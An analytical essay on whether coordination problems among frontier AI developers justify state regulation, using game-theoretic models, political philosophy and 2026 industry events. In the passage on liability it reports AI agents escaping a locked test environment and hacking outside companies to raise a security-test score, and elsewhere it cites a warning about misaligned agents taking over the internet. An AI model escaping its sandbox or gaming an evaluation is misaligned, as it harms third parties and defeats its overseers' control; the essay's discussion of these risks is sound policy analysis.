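# Coordination problems as a justification for state regulation of AI development

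## The argument and what it has to show

A coordination problem occurs when people acting separately end up worse off, by their own standards, than they could by acting together. One common argument for state regulation of artificial intelligence starts from the claim that the companies building the most capable AI systems face such a problem. Each would prefer that they all proceed more carefully, but each moves fast because the others do. On this argument, a state can hold all the companies to the same rule, which they cannot do themselves.

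Suppose a company has finished training a model, and its testers want two more months with it because it sometimes does things nobody authorised. The managers would agree if they thought their closest rivals would also wait. But they expect the rivals to release within weeks and take their customers, so they release too. Managers at the rival companies reason the same way, and all the companies release their models with less testing than any of the managers wanted.

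The real cases from the autumn of 2026 are messier, because some companies did wait. On 28 September, OpenAI put off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). So a company can hold back alone, but it risks losing ground to its rivals.

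A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, bases its definition on computation. The bill covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A binding rule is one backed by law and penalties, unlike a pledge, which a company may withdraw.

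The definition above uses "coordination problem" in a wide sense. Game theorists often reserve the term for pure coordination problems, where everyone wants to match the others and nobody gains by breaking a common rule, such as driving on the right. In the wide sense, a company may or may not gain by breaking the rule, so calling the AI race a coordination problem does not settle whether the rule needs penalties.

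### The steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier developers acting separately reach a result that most of them think worse than restraint by all.
2. A common rule would improve on that result.
3. Voluntary means, such as pledges and reputation, do much worse than a rule that a state enforces.
4. The gain is important enough to justify force.
5. So a state may make such rules for frontier developers and enforce them.

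Two further claims tend to travel with the argument, and neither follows from it.

6. Developers have a moral duty to obey those rules.
7. This particular rule, the one in the bill on the table, is the right one.

In 2023 the philosopher Tim Juvshik stated this case for regulation plainly in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*. He was responding to an open letter from that March, in which thousands of researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nobody could enforce the pause. Juvshik compared the laboratories to the inhabitants of a city that wants a subway. Everyone gains if everyone pays, but each person does better by keeping the money and riding anyway, and if everyone reasons that way, the subway is never built. Similarly, a company that pauses lets its rivals get ahead, and they share the benefits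 of safer development without pausing themselves. Where trust and goodwill are too weak to prevent this, he argued, regulation is often the only alternative, and it has to be enforceable through measures such as large fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

The comparison is useful but imprecise in two places. Juvshik calls AI itself a public good, but companies sell access to it and can refuse anyone who does not pay. The lower risk that careful development would bring does resemble the subway, because nobody can be shut out of it. He also defines a collective action problem as one in which each member benefits from not doing what would help the group. The managers in the example above do not fit that definition, because they would wait if they expected the others to. Which description fits the real developers depends on how each ranks the possible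 outcomes, and it greatly affects how much force a rule would need.

Since he wrote, the European Union and some American states have passed binding laws, including the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, California's SB 53 and Connecticut's SB 5. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December 2026 that Congress has passed no comprehensive statute.

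### How much the developers' own conduct supports

The first step is a claim about what developers prefer, and the most obvious evidence is what their leaders say. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Together, these claims are very nearly steps 1 and 2. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed within hours. On 30 November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Amodei and OpenAI's founders both published new proposals for limits, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact.

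Companies can make such statements without giving anything up, though, and a company in the lead may have its own reasons for wanting the whole field to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's description of the race but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. The delays are better evidence. Scripps News's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling them "costly", and a company that gives up weeks of a short lead probably does want more caution than the market rewards.

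It is also unclear what kind of "restraint by all" the developers agree on. Step 1 requires at least one definite alternative that most of them would prefer to the status quo. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants to slow it down. Axios reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also for continuing to build smarter AI. These people all dislike the present race, but that doesn't show that they prefer the same alternative. A modest slowdown looks like a fair candidate, much more so than a full stop.

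Step 2 can fail even when everybody wants the rule, if companies can comply on paper and carry on as before. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could design a requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says that Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping another for its real policy. If he is right, the present race should be compared with the rule as inspectors could apply it, which may be much weaker than the rule as drafted.

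The same delays that support step 1 also count against step 3, because if OpenAI and Anthropic can each hold back alone, voluntary means may work. Amodei calls his theory of how they might work the Race to the Top. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate this effect, but he does not think it is enough. He now wants Congress to give the government authority to block training or releases, and writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also reports his view that companies' own commitments are insufficient without enforceable standards for the whole industry.

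The important word in his sentence is "universal". Voluntary restraint by two companies out of five may achieve very little if the other three set the pace, and it may not last, because the companies that hold back lose ground. In September the leading laboratories did sign a voluntary accord at the White House. Still, a few months of mixed conduct cannot establish that voluntary means do *much* worse, and some of their weakness may come from the law. Amodei notes that certain forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and would need government support. A state could remove such an obstacle without imposing requirements on anyone.

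Step 4 concerns the stakes. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that is even a modest possibility, a fine or a blocked release seems minor by comparison. But this is one executive's estimate, and step 1 is only the claim that *most* developers prefer restraint. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated would see no benefit to itself in being made to wait, so the argument needs a reason for using force on that company in particular.

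### Power, legitimacy and authority

A state may have the power to make developers comply without having the right to do so. Philosophers call a state a *de facto* authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey its commands, because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has the right to give them. That belief may be mistaken, so a *de facto* authority is not necessarily a rightful one.

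Legitimacy, in the moral sense, is the rightfulness of political power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber instead used the word for people's belief that a regime is rightful. When AI executives ask for regulation, they provide evidence of legitimacy only in Weber's sense. John Rawls, who used the word in the moral sense, thought legitimacy primarily concerned whether the state's use of coercion is justified. Joseph Raz, who also used it morally, held that a legitimate authority creates obligations to obey as well.

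The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates three possible meanings of political authority, and one of Amodei's proposals illustrates how they differ. He wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Suppose Congress settles on 60 days and a company starts using its new model this way on day 50.

If the state has only the *liberty to rule*, it is morally justified in issuing the rule and fining the company, but the company may have done nothing wrong by starting early.

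If the state has the *power to create duties*, the company did do wrong. Starting on day 50 might have been perfectly acceptable before the law passed, and Congress changed that by passing it. The company would also do wrong by obstructing the officials who come to enforce the rule. (Some philosophers accept the duty not to obstruct and reject the duty to obey.)

A state with the *right to rule* has both the liberty and the power, as well as a claim on the company's obedience, so the company owes it to the state to wait.

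Step 5 covers only the liberty to rule. Claim 6, the duty to obey, requires the power to create duties. Most theorists hold that such a duty would rest on a content-independent reason, which comes from who made the rule or how they made it, not from the merits of its content. On this view, the company should wait until day 60 because Congress chose 60.

The general form of the argument is old. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that without a sovereign everyone's survival is under threat, so it is rational for all to agree to a ruler who can protect them. He thought a sovereign's authority is legitimate for as long as the protection lasts, even if people submitted to it under threat, and he did not distinguish effective from legitimate authority. On his view, once a state keeps order, claim 6 almost follows. A century later, David Hume argued that people ought to obey the state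 because it brings public benefits that it cannot produce unless they comply. He denied that people consent to a government just by staying in its territory, any more than a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain by not jumping into the sea.

Present-day arguments about AI resemble Hume's more than Hobbes's, but both men were defending government against the prospect of having none. A developer can object to a waiting period without wanting to abolish the state. The argument therefore has to weigh the gain from one more rule, made by a state that already keeps order, and that gain could be large or small. Most later philosophers have also required more than benefit to justify state authority. Consent theorists such as A. John Simmons hold that nobody acquires a power to impose duties on others unless those others agree to it. On that view, a state's AI rules could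 do a great deal of good and developers would still have no duty to obey them.

Someone could accept every other claim and still doubt claim 7, that this rule is the right one. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself. Either wait might improve on the race if it applied to everyone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they govern. He says large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models cannot. AI safety advocates reply that small models also carry risks, especially those that anyone can download and alter. This dispute is about whom the rule should cover and how much it should cost them, and people could have it even if they agreed that frontier developers are caught in a race.

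## What kind of coordination problem AI developers face

How much force a common rule for AI developers would need depends on what each developer would do if it expected the others to follow the rule. Game theorists study questions like this with simple models called games. A game lists each party's choices and gives each party a number, called a payoff, for every combination of choices, with higher numbers for outcomes the party prefers. The four games below have two developers, A and B, and invented payoffs. Each table cell lists A's payoff first.

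### Four games

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, want to warn each other about dangerous incidents, and each must pick a format for its reports. Neither cares which format they use as long as they both use the same one. This is a pure coordination problem, like choosing a side of the road to drive on.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

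The game has two equilibria, one where both parties use format 1 and one where both use format 2. They are equilibria because neither party can gain by switching alone. A rule-maker only has to announce which format to use. Once A expects B to use format 1, A would lose four points by switching to format 2, so nobody needs to inspect A or threaten it with a fine.

Now suppose A has already built its software around format 1, and B has built its own around format 2.

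| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

Both developers prefer either agreement to none, but each has a reason to hold out for its own format, and if both hold out, both get nothing. Somebody has to choose the format, and the choice gives one developer 5 points and the other 3. Tossing a coin would give each of them 4 on average. The rule still needs no penalties, because the developer whose format was rejected would fall from 3 to 0 if it used that format anyway, though it may object to the choice for years.

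Neither of these games involves a temptation to cut corners. The managers imagined earlier, who would test a model for two more months if their rivals did the same, face an assurance problem, in which each party will cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will.

| | B goes carefully | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes carefully** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

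Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which they both go carefully. Going fast together is also an equilibrium, because a developer that slows down alone sees its payoff drop from 2 to 0. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will go carefully. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from going carefully and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from going fast. Going carefully has the higher expected payoff only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two thirds.

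Two thirds is a demanding threshold. If A puts the probability at 60%, going carefully is worth 2.4 and going fast is worth 2.6, so A goes fast even though it would much rather they both went carefully. If B reasons the same way, both go fast, which confirms each developer's suspicion of the other.

Coordination gets harder with more rivals. Suppose there are five developers, and one going fast is enough to spoil the result for the careful ones. If A thinks each of its four rivals is 90% likely to go carefully, and treats their decisions as independent, the chance that all four will do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just short of the two thirds A needs, so A goes fast even though it trusts each rival quite a lot.

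A rule-maker facing an assurance problem mostly needs to raise developers' confidence in one another, for instance by inspecting them and publishing the findings. A small penalty would also help. An expected fine of 0.5 for going fast would lower the confidence A needs from two thirds to one half.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Confidence that the other party will cooperate therefore does not help.

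| | B goes carefully | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes carefully** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A goes fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B goes carefully, developer A gets 5 by going fast and 3 by going carefully. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by going carefully. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by going carefully. Proving to A that B will be careful doesn't solve this, because A would still get more by going fast. A rule-maker has to change the payoffs, most obviously by penalizing developers that go fast.

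### How large the penalty has to be

A developer deciding whether to break a rule considers the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, going fast gains A two points against a careful rival and one point against a fast rival. An expected fine above two points therefore makes being careful A's best choice whatever the rival does.

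If regulators catch only one violation in four, the fine must exceed 8 points. That is more than the 5 points a developer can win by racing alone, and a real company might not be able to pay the equivalent. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 20. If regulators raise the chance to one in two, a fine just over 4 is enough, so better inspection can substitute for harsher punishment. Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be lower than the real chance.

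A penalty that is too small can create a different problem from the one it was meant to solve. Suppose the expected fine for going fast is 1.5.

| | B goes carefully | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes carefully** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| **A goes fast** | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If its rival goes fast, A now prefers to go carefully and get 0 instead of losing half a point. If its rival goes carefully, A still prefers to go fast, because 3.5 is more than 3. Each developer wants the other to be the careful one. In both stable outcomes, one developer goes fast and the other goes carefully, and the careful one gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had with no rule. A developer could try to get the other to go carefully by committing early and visibly to speed, for example by promising customers a release date.

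Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game. The more a developer trusts its rival to be careful, the more reason it has to go fast. With these numbers, A goes fast whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful, so a regulator who reassured the developers about each other would make things worse. This problem arises for any expected fine between 1 and 2. A fine below 1 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, with slightly lower payoffs for everyone.

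None of these thresholds applies to actual companies, since nobody has measured their payoffs. In general, the same fine can be unnecessary, helpful, useless or harmful, depending on how the developers rank the four outcomes.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known early model of a race to the bottom on AI safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system does not cause a disaster. The teams also differ in their "enmity", meaning how much they mind losing.

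In the model, when all teams can see each other's skill, a larger lead allows the leading team to be safer, as one would expect. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a rival's safe win is worth half that, and a disaster is worth nothing. The leader's skill advantage is 0.2. If it chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Overtaking is then worth about 0.4 to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it overtakes. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, where overtaking is worth no more to the runner-up than staying behind. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead were twice as large, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken.

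So a close rival makes the leader less careful. Adding teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. But their model assumes a definite finish line and a prize that outweighs everything else, and a company selling a new AI model every few months is in a rather different position.

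Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave a more general account in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They noted that the race might never end, with companies competing to stay ahead instead of to reach a final goal. They assumed at least a moderate advantage to moving first but admitted that it might not exist, since later entrants can often learn from the pioneer's research. They also assumed that companies are interested only in profit, which they found implausible but used as a kind of worst case.

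Their condition for cooperation is the calculation from the assurance problem with letters in place of numbers. Let *a* be the payoff from mutual care, *b* the payoff from being careful alone, *c* the payoff from going fast alone and *d* the payoff when both go fast. Care is rational for a developer if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each letter corresponds to one of five factors that make cooperation more likely. High trust means a higher *p*. Shared upside makes mutual care worth more (*a* goes up), and low exposure makes being careful alone hurt less (*b* goes up). Low advantage leaves less to gain from exploiting a careful rival (*c* goes down), and shared downside makes a race worse for everyone in it (*d* goes down). In the assurance problem above, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the confidence a developer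 needs from two thirds to one half. A state therefore has several options besides fines, such as reducing exposure by buying from developers that wait.

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem more loosely than many theorists do. They require only that going fast be in a developer's interest given what it expects others to do, while the stricter definition requires that it be in the developer's interest whatever others do. Their definition therefore covers both the assurance problem and the prisoner's dilemma, so readers who cite the paper as evidence that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma claim more than it supports. Askell and colleagues also leave open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all.

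They thought that games played only once make the prospects for cooperation look too gloomy, because real companies interact repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that breaks a mutual understanding gains two points once. If its rival responds by going fast in every later round, the developer loses two points in each of them, so cheating is a mistake if it expects more than one further round. The repeated game can then resemble an assurance problem. But they also warned that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played once, and that possibility looks less remote now than in 2019.

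Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic about repetition. He points out that it sustains cooperation only if the players are patient, the game has no fixed end, and each player can see what the others do. He argues that AI development does not meet these demanding conditions. His doubt about visibility seems well founded, because a developer cannot watch everything a rival does inside its data centres.

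His larger claim is that AI development has all five features of what he calls a structural tragedy. Several actors decide independently, their choices harm others, each does better by not cooperating whatever the rest do, all would gain from cooperation, and enforcement is difficult. He also constructs an index on which governing transformative AI scores as orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons. This working paper extends the older models more than it tests them. He assumes that each developer does better by going fast whatever the others do, but this is the disputed point that separates a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance problem. His framework also gives each actor only two choices, although real companies can slow down one activity and continue with another.

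Regulation can also make things worse in these models. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and three co-authors, simulates a population of developers who either take precautions or skip them, and who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. Skipping precautions is quicker and cheaper but carries a risk of a setback. In a short race, the outcome depends on the size of that risk. If it is high, developers take precautions anyway. If it is low, skipping them is better for both society and the developer, so a rule requiring them does harm. The range in between is the only one in which developers skip precautions that society would want them to take. In a long race, society would gain under some conditions if developers took more risks.

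This is a useful corrective, but it depends on how the model counts harm. In the model, a setback mostly means that a developer loses what it has earned, though Han and his co-authors report similar results when setbacks hit the whole group. If one developer's accident could damage people who have nothing to do with AI, a rule would help in more cases. The model does at least help identify the right question about any proposed rule, which is whether the danger falls in the range where developers will not deal with it themselves.

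### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) reproduces the text. The signatories warn that AI capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as being for use "if it ever becomes necessary".

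Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic noted that its chief executive and several founders had signed it. OpenAI's endorsement was more conditional. It wrote that the world will need to pace AI at some point if acceleration "may be so high" as to require it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

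Axios calls the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits an assurance problem, where, as in a prisoner's dilemma without fines, mutual care is better than a mutual race and being careful alone is the worst outcome. The games differ in what a developer does when it is confident that its rivals are being careful. It joins them in an assurance problem but takes advantage of them in a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories do not address what a developer would do in that situation.

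Some of their individual comments fit one game better than the other. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, writes that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally and that survival requires coordination, which again fits both games. His colleague Jason Wolfe writes that competitive pressure by default rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk, which sounds closer to a prisoner's dilemma. He wants international coordination that countries can verify. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, says he does not know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to plan for one. Someone with his view could sign without believing that the companies are in a harmful race today.

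The letter was worded so that people with different views could sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security problems to the replacement of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is as ambiguous as possible, but thinks that was the right decision because the aim was to gather many important names. The ambiguity was probably sensible politics, but it makes the letter weaker evidence of a shared preference, because two people can sign the same sentence while ranking the four outcomes differently.

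Andrew Trask compared an early count of signatures with LinkedIn's staff figures for each company and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's (including Google DeepMind). Senior people signed at a higher rate than these averages. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The low percentages do not show that most staff oppose pacing, since some employees may have kept quiet because they disagreed and others because they worried about their jobs.

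Employees and their companies can also want different things. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its vice-president of AI research, Dawn Song, signed the letter, but seven weeks later Meta's chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown. The games treat each company as a single player with one ranking, so a prediction of what Meta will do should use the ranking of whoever makes its decisions.

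### Zuckerberg's objection

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg responded to the calls for a slowdown in a post saying that every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace needed to train its models safely, and can do so by itself. Meta had delayed its AI agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him on the delay: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he made much the same argument later in the month.

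He gave two main reasons. The first is that people will not want to use agents that do not do what they ask, so companies profit from alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a Telugu report that includes his full post in English, quotes his prediction that "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." His second reason is that companies face significant liability if their models cause harm.

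In terms of the games, Zuckerberg claims that customers and courts already impose an expected fine of more than 2. If so, each company does best by going carefully whatever the others do, and there is no coordination problem to solve. This position is coherent, and something like it holds in other industries. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of their failures. Zuckerberg's argument, however, relies only on liability and market pressure.

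The same paper describes the limits of relying on customers and courts. Customers can punish a developer for poor safety only if they can recognise it, and they may not find out until after an accident. They also have less reason to care about harm to others. In the July incident at OpenAI, for example, Axios reported that the company's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a security test. The victims were not harmed as OpenAI customers. They could sue, but liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, and the disasters that worry the letter's signatories could cost far more.

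Five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had described something much more like a race. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August, he discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human direction. He calls it a "dilemma" that any lab that does not devote substantial computing power to this will inevitably fall behind once the technology works. He also writes that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If two months are worth that much, a company that waits two months while its rivals continue gives up a great deal.

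The two statements do not quite contradict each other. Customers notice when an agent deletes their files, so a company may well have enough reason to fix that by itself. But they cannot see how much computing power a company spends on self-improvement, and a lab that holds back there gains no obvious commercial reward. Zuckerberg would resolve the dilemma by spending most computing power on serving people and enough on self-improvement to stay competitive. How much is enough depends on what rivals spend, so even on his own account Meta cannot decide the amount alone. He also writes that the labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately" if there is any sign of harmful behaviour in such systems, but he does not say how.

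### Disagreement about the danger

Part of the dispute between Meta and its rivals may come from different estimates of the risk, and this could matter more than any difference in how willing they are to cooperate. Breaking the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above into parts shows how. Suppose that two developers moving at the same pace earn 3 each, and that if one gets ahead, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Each developer that goes fast also imposes an expected harm of 1 on both. Subtracting the harm gives the payoffs in the table: 3 each for mutual care, 3 − 2 = 1 each for a mutual race, 6 − 1 = 5 for going fast alone, and 1 − 1 = 0 for being careful alone.

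A developer that accepts all the commercial figures but thinks the harm is zero values a mutual race at 3, the same as mutual care, so it sees no problem for a rule to fix. A developer that puts the harm at 4 will be careful whatever its rival does. Being careful earns it 3 instead of 2 if the rival is also careful, and loses it 3 instead of 5 if the rival is not. Only developers with estimates between these extremes think they face a coordination problem. A company that seems selfish to its rivals may be less worried about the harm than they are, in which case better assurances about what those rivals are doing would not change its mind.

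Zuckerberg appears to be less worried. In his August essay, he finds it surprising that so much of what AI developers say is "filled with doom." He also thinks that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign competitors get ahead, and that concentrating AI in a few hands is dangerous. He may therefore prefer the present race to a slowdown by all the American companies. If he does, the claim that developers would prefer restraint by all is false for Meta.

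Opinions also differ within companies. Ya Libnan reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their companies' strongest models. Their managers have delayed some work but continue to build new systems.

### How much public statements reveal

A developer's promise to be careful is less informative when developers that do not mean it also have a reason to make it, as in the assurance problem. If A intends to go carefully, it gets 4 when B is careful and 0 when B is not. If A secretly intends to go fast, it gets 3 when B is careful and 2 when B is not. A wants B to be careful in both cases, so in both cases it has a reason to promise care. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990, and it also holds for the prisoner's dilemma. In the pure coordination problem, by contrast, B can believe A's announcement that it will use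 format 1, because A would only hurt itself by misleading B.

Calls for a law are not much better evidence of which game developers are in. In either game, a developer would rather everyone took care than everyone raced, so it should welcome a rule that effectively binds everyone. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, says there is "no path forward without regulation". This is some evidence that he prefers restraint by all, but very little evidence about whether Microsoft would keep to a voluntary agreement that nobody could check.

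Some people give these statements a more hostile interpretation. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) covers an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The allegation is not evidence of an illegal agreement, but the suit raises a difficulty for the argument that somebody should solve the companies' coordination problem simply because they have one. As Askell and colleagues point out, firms in a price war also have a coordination problem, and their customers are better off if the firms never solve it. The argument for regulation therefore depends on racing being bad for the public, which the developers' preferences cannot establish.

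The costly delays remain the better evidence. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model. The company had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing, which would recover some of the lost time.

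In both the assurance problem and the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that expects its rivals to go fast should not delay. Yet Meta says it delayed without asking anyone else to, and Anthropic postponed its training run without a binding agreement. Perhaps they expected more restraint from their rivals than their public warnings suggest. Some of the delay may also have been ordinary engineering trouble that managers preferred to describe as caution, which outsiders have no good way to check. But the most natural explanation is that a modest amount of care is in a company's own interest, because an embarrassing failure would hurt it more than losing a few weeks of its lead. The tables don't show that care comes in degrees. If this explanation is right, the coordination problem concerns the additional care that companies would like everyone to take but will not take alone.

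Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether taking additional care is an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma. The best test would be to see what a company does when it has good reason to believe that its rivals are holding back and that nobody would notice if it didn't do the same. A probability would be misleadingly precise, but self-improvement research seems the most likely place for a true prisoner's dilemma, because the possible advantage is large and rivals cannot easily see who is pursuing it.

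A regulator who does not know which game developers are in still has a reason to start with inspection. In an assurance problem, inspectors give each developer grounds for believing that the others are careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, they make violations more likely to be detected, so a smaller fine is enough to deter them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests one limit on what inspectors should publish. Telling a leading developer that its rivals have completed their safety tests may encourage it to wait until its own are complete, but telling it that a rival has nearly caught up could make it less willing to wait.

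## What driving rules show and where the comparison fails

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is the standard example of a coordination problem that a rule can solve, and it makes regulation look easy. Suppose cars have just arrived on an island that has no traffic laws. Keeping left and keeping right would work equally well, but people will die if some drivers do one and some do the other. The island's council passes a law that everyone must keep right. Each driver now expects oncoming drivers to keep right, and so has an excellent reason to do the same. The police have little to do, because anyone who drives on the left will soon collide with oncoming traffic.

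A law requiring people to drive on the right works by changing what drivers expect of each other. Even people who despise the council that passed it, or would have preferred the left, will follow it as long as they expect everyone else to. Using this example to argue for AI regulation implies that companies would be as glad to have a rule and as willing to follow it, which is true for some possible AI rules but badly wrong for others.

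### Lewis's definition of a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of rules like this one in his book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis drew heavily on Hume, who gave the example of two men rowing a boat. They have to row in time to move at all, and they do so without promising each other anything.

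Lewis starts with a situation that keeps recurring, such as two cars approaching each other, and a regularity in how a group of people behave in it. As Wikisum's *Lewis* summarises the definition, the regularity is a convention if and only if everyone knows that, whenever the situation arises:

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone prefers to conform as long as everyone else does, because the situation is a coordination problem and the regularity is a coordination equilibrium.

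Lewis required common knowledge, which means that each driver not only knows these things but also knows that the others know them, and so on. A driver who has read the new law but suspects that the oncoming driver has not should slow down.

In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing their own choice alone, as in any equilibrium, and nobody would gain if one other person changed theirs. When everyone keeps right, a driver is worse off if she swerves left or if the oncoming driver does. Lewis reserved the term "coordination problem" for situations with at least two such equilibria, so a convention is always somewhat arbitrary, because people could have settled on a different one.

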